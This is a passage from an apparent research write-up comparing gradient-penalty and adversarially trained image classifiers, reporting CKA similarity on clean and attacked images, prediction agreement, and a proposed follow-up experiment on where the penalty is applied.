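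On attacked images, the gap at the matched budget is 0.13, more than three times as large as on unaltered images. The two kinds of network arrange unaltered images similarly but respond differently to attacks, even though the attacks succeed equally often. The experimenter could check whether both networks fail on the same images, and whether adversarial examples made for one also fool the other.

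The penalty network's predictions on clean images agree with those of the matched adversarial network 87% of the time, almost as often as with those of another penalty network (89%). The difference in representation therefore has little effect on how the networks classify clean images. It might matter more for another task that reuses the same layer, such as recognising new classes, but this would need a separate test.

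These scores don't identify the cause of the remaining gap. It may exist because the penalty acts only at the training images. To test this, the experimenter could train a third set of networks with the penalty computed at attacked images and match their robust accuracy in the same way. If their CKA with the adversarial networks on attacked images rose from 0.79 to nearly 0.92, the gap would probably be due to penalizing the slope only at the training images. If it stayed near 0.79, the cause would more likely be the penalty itself or some other part of the training recipe.
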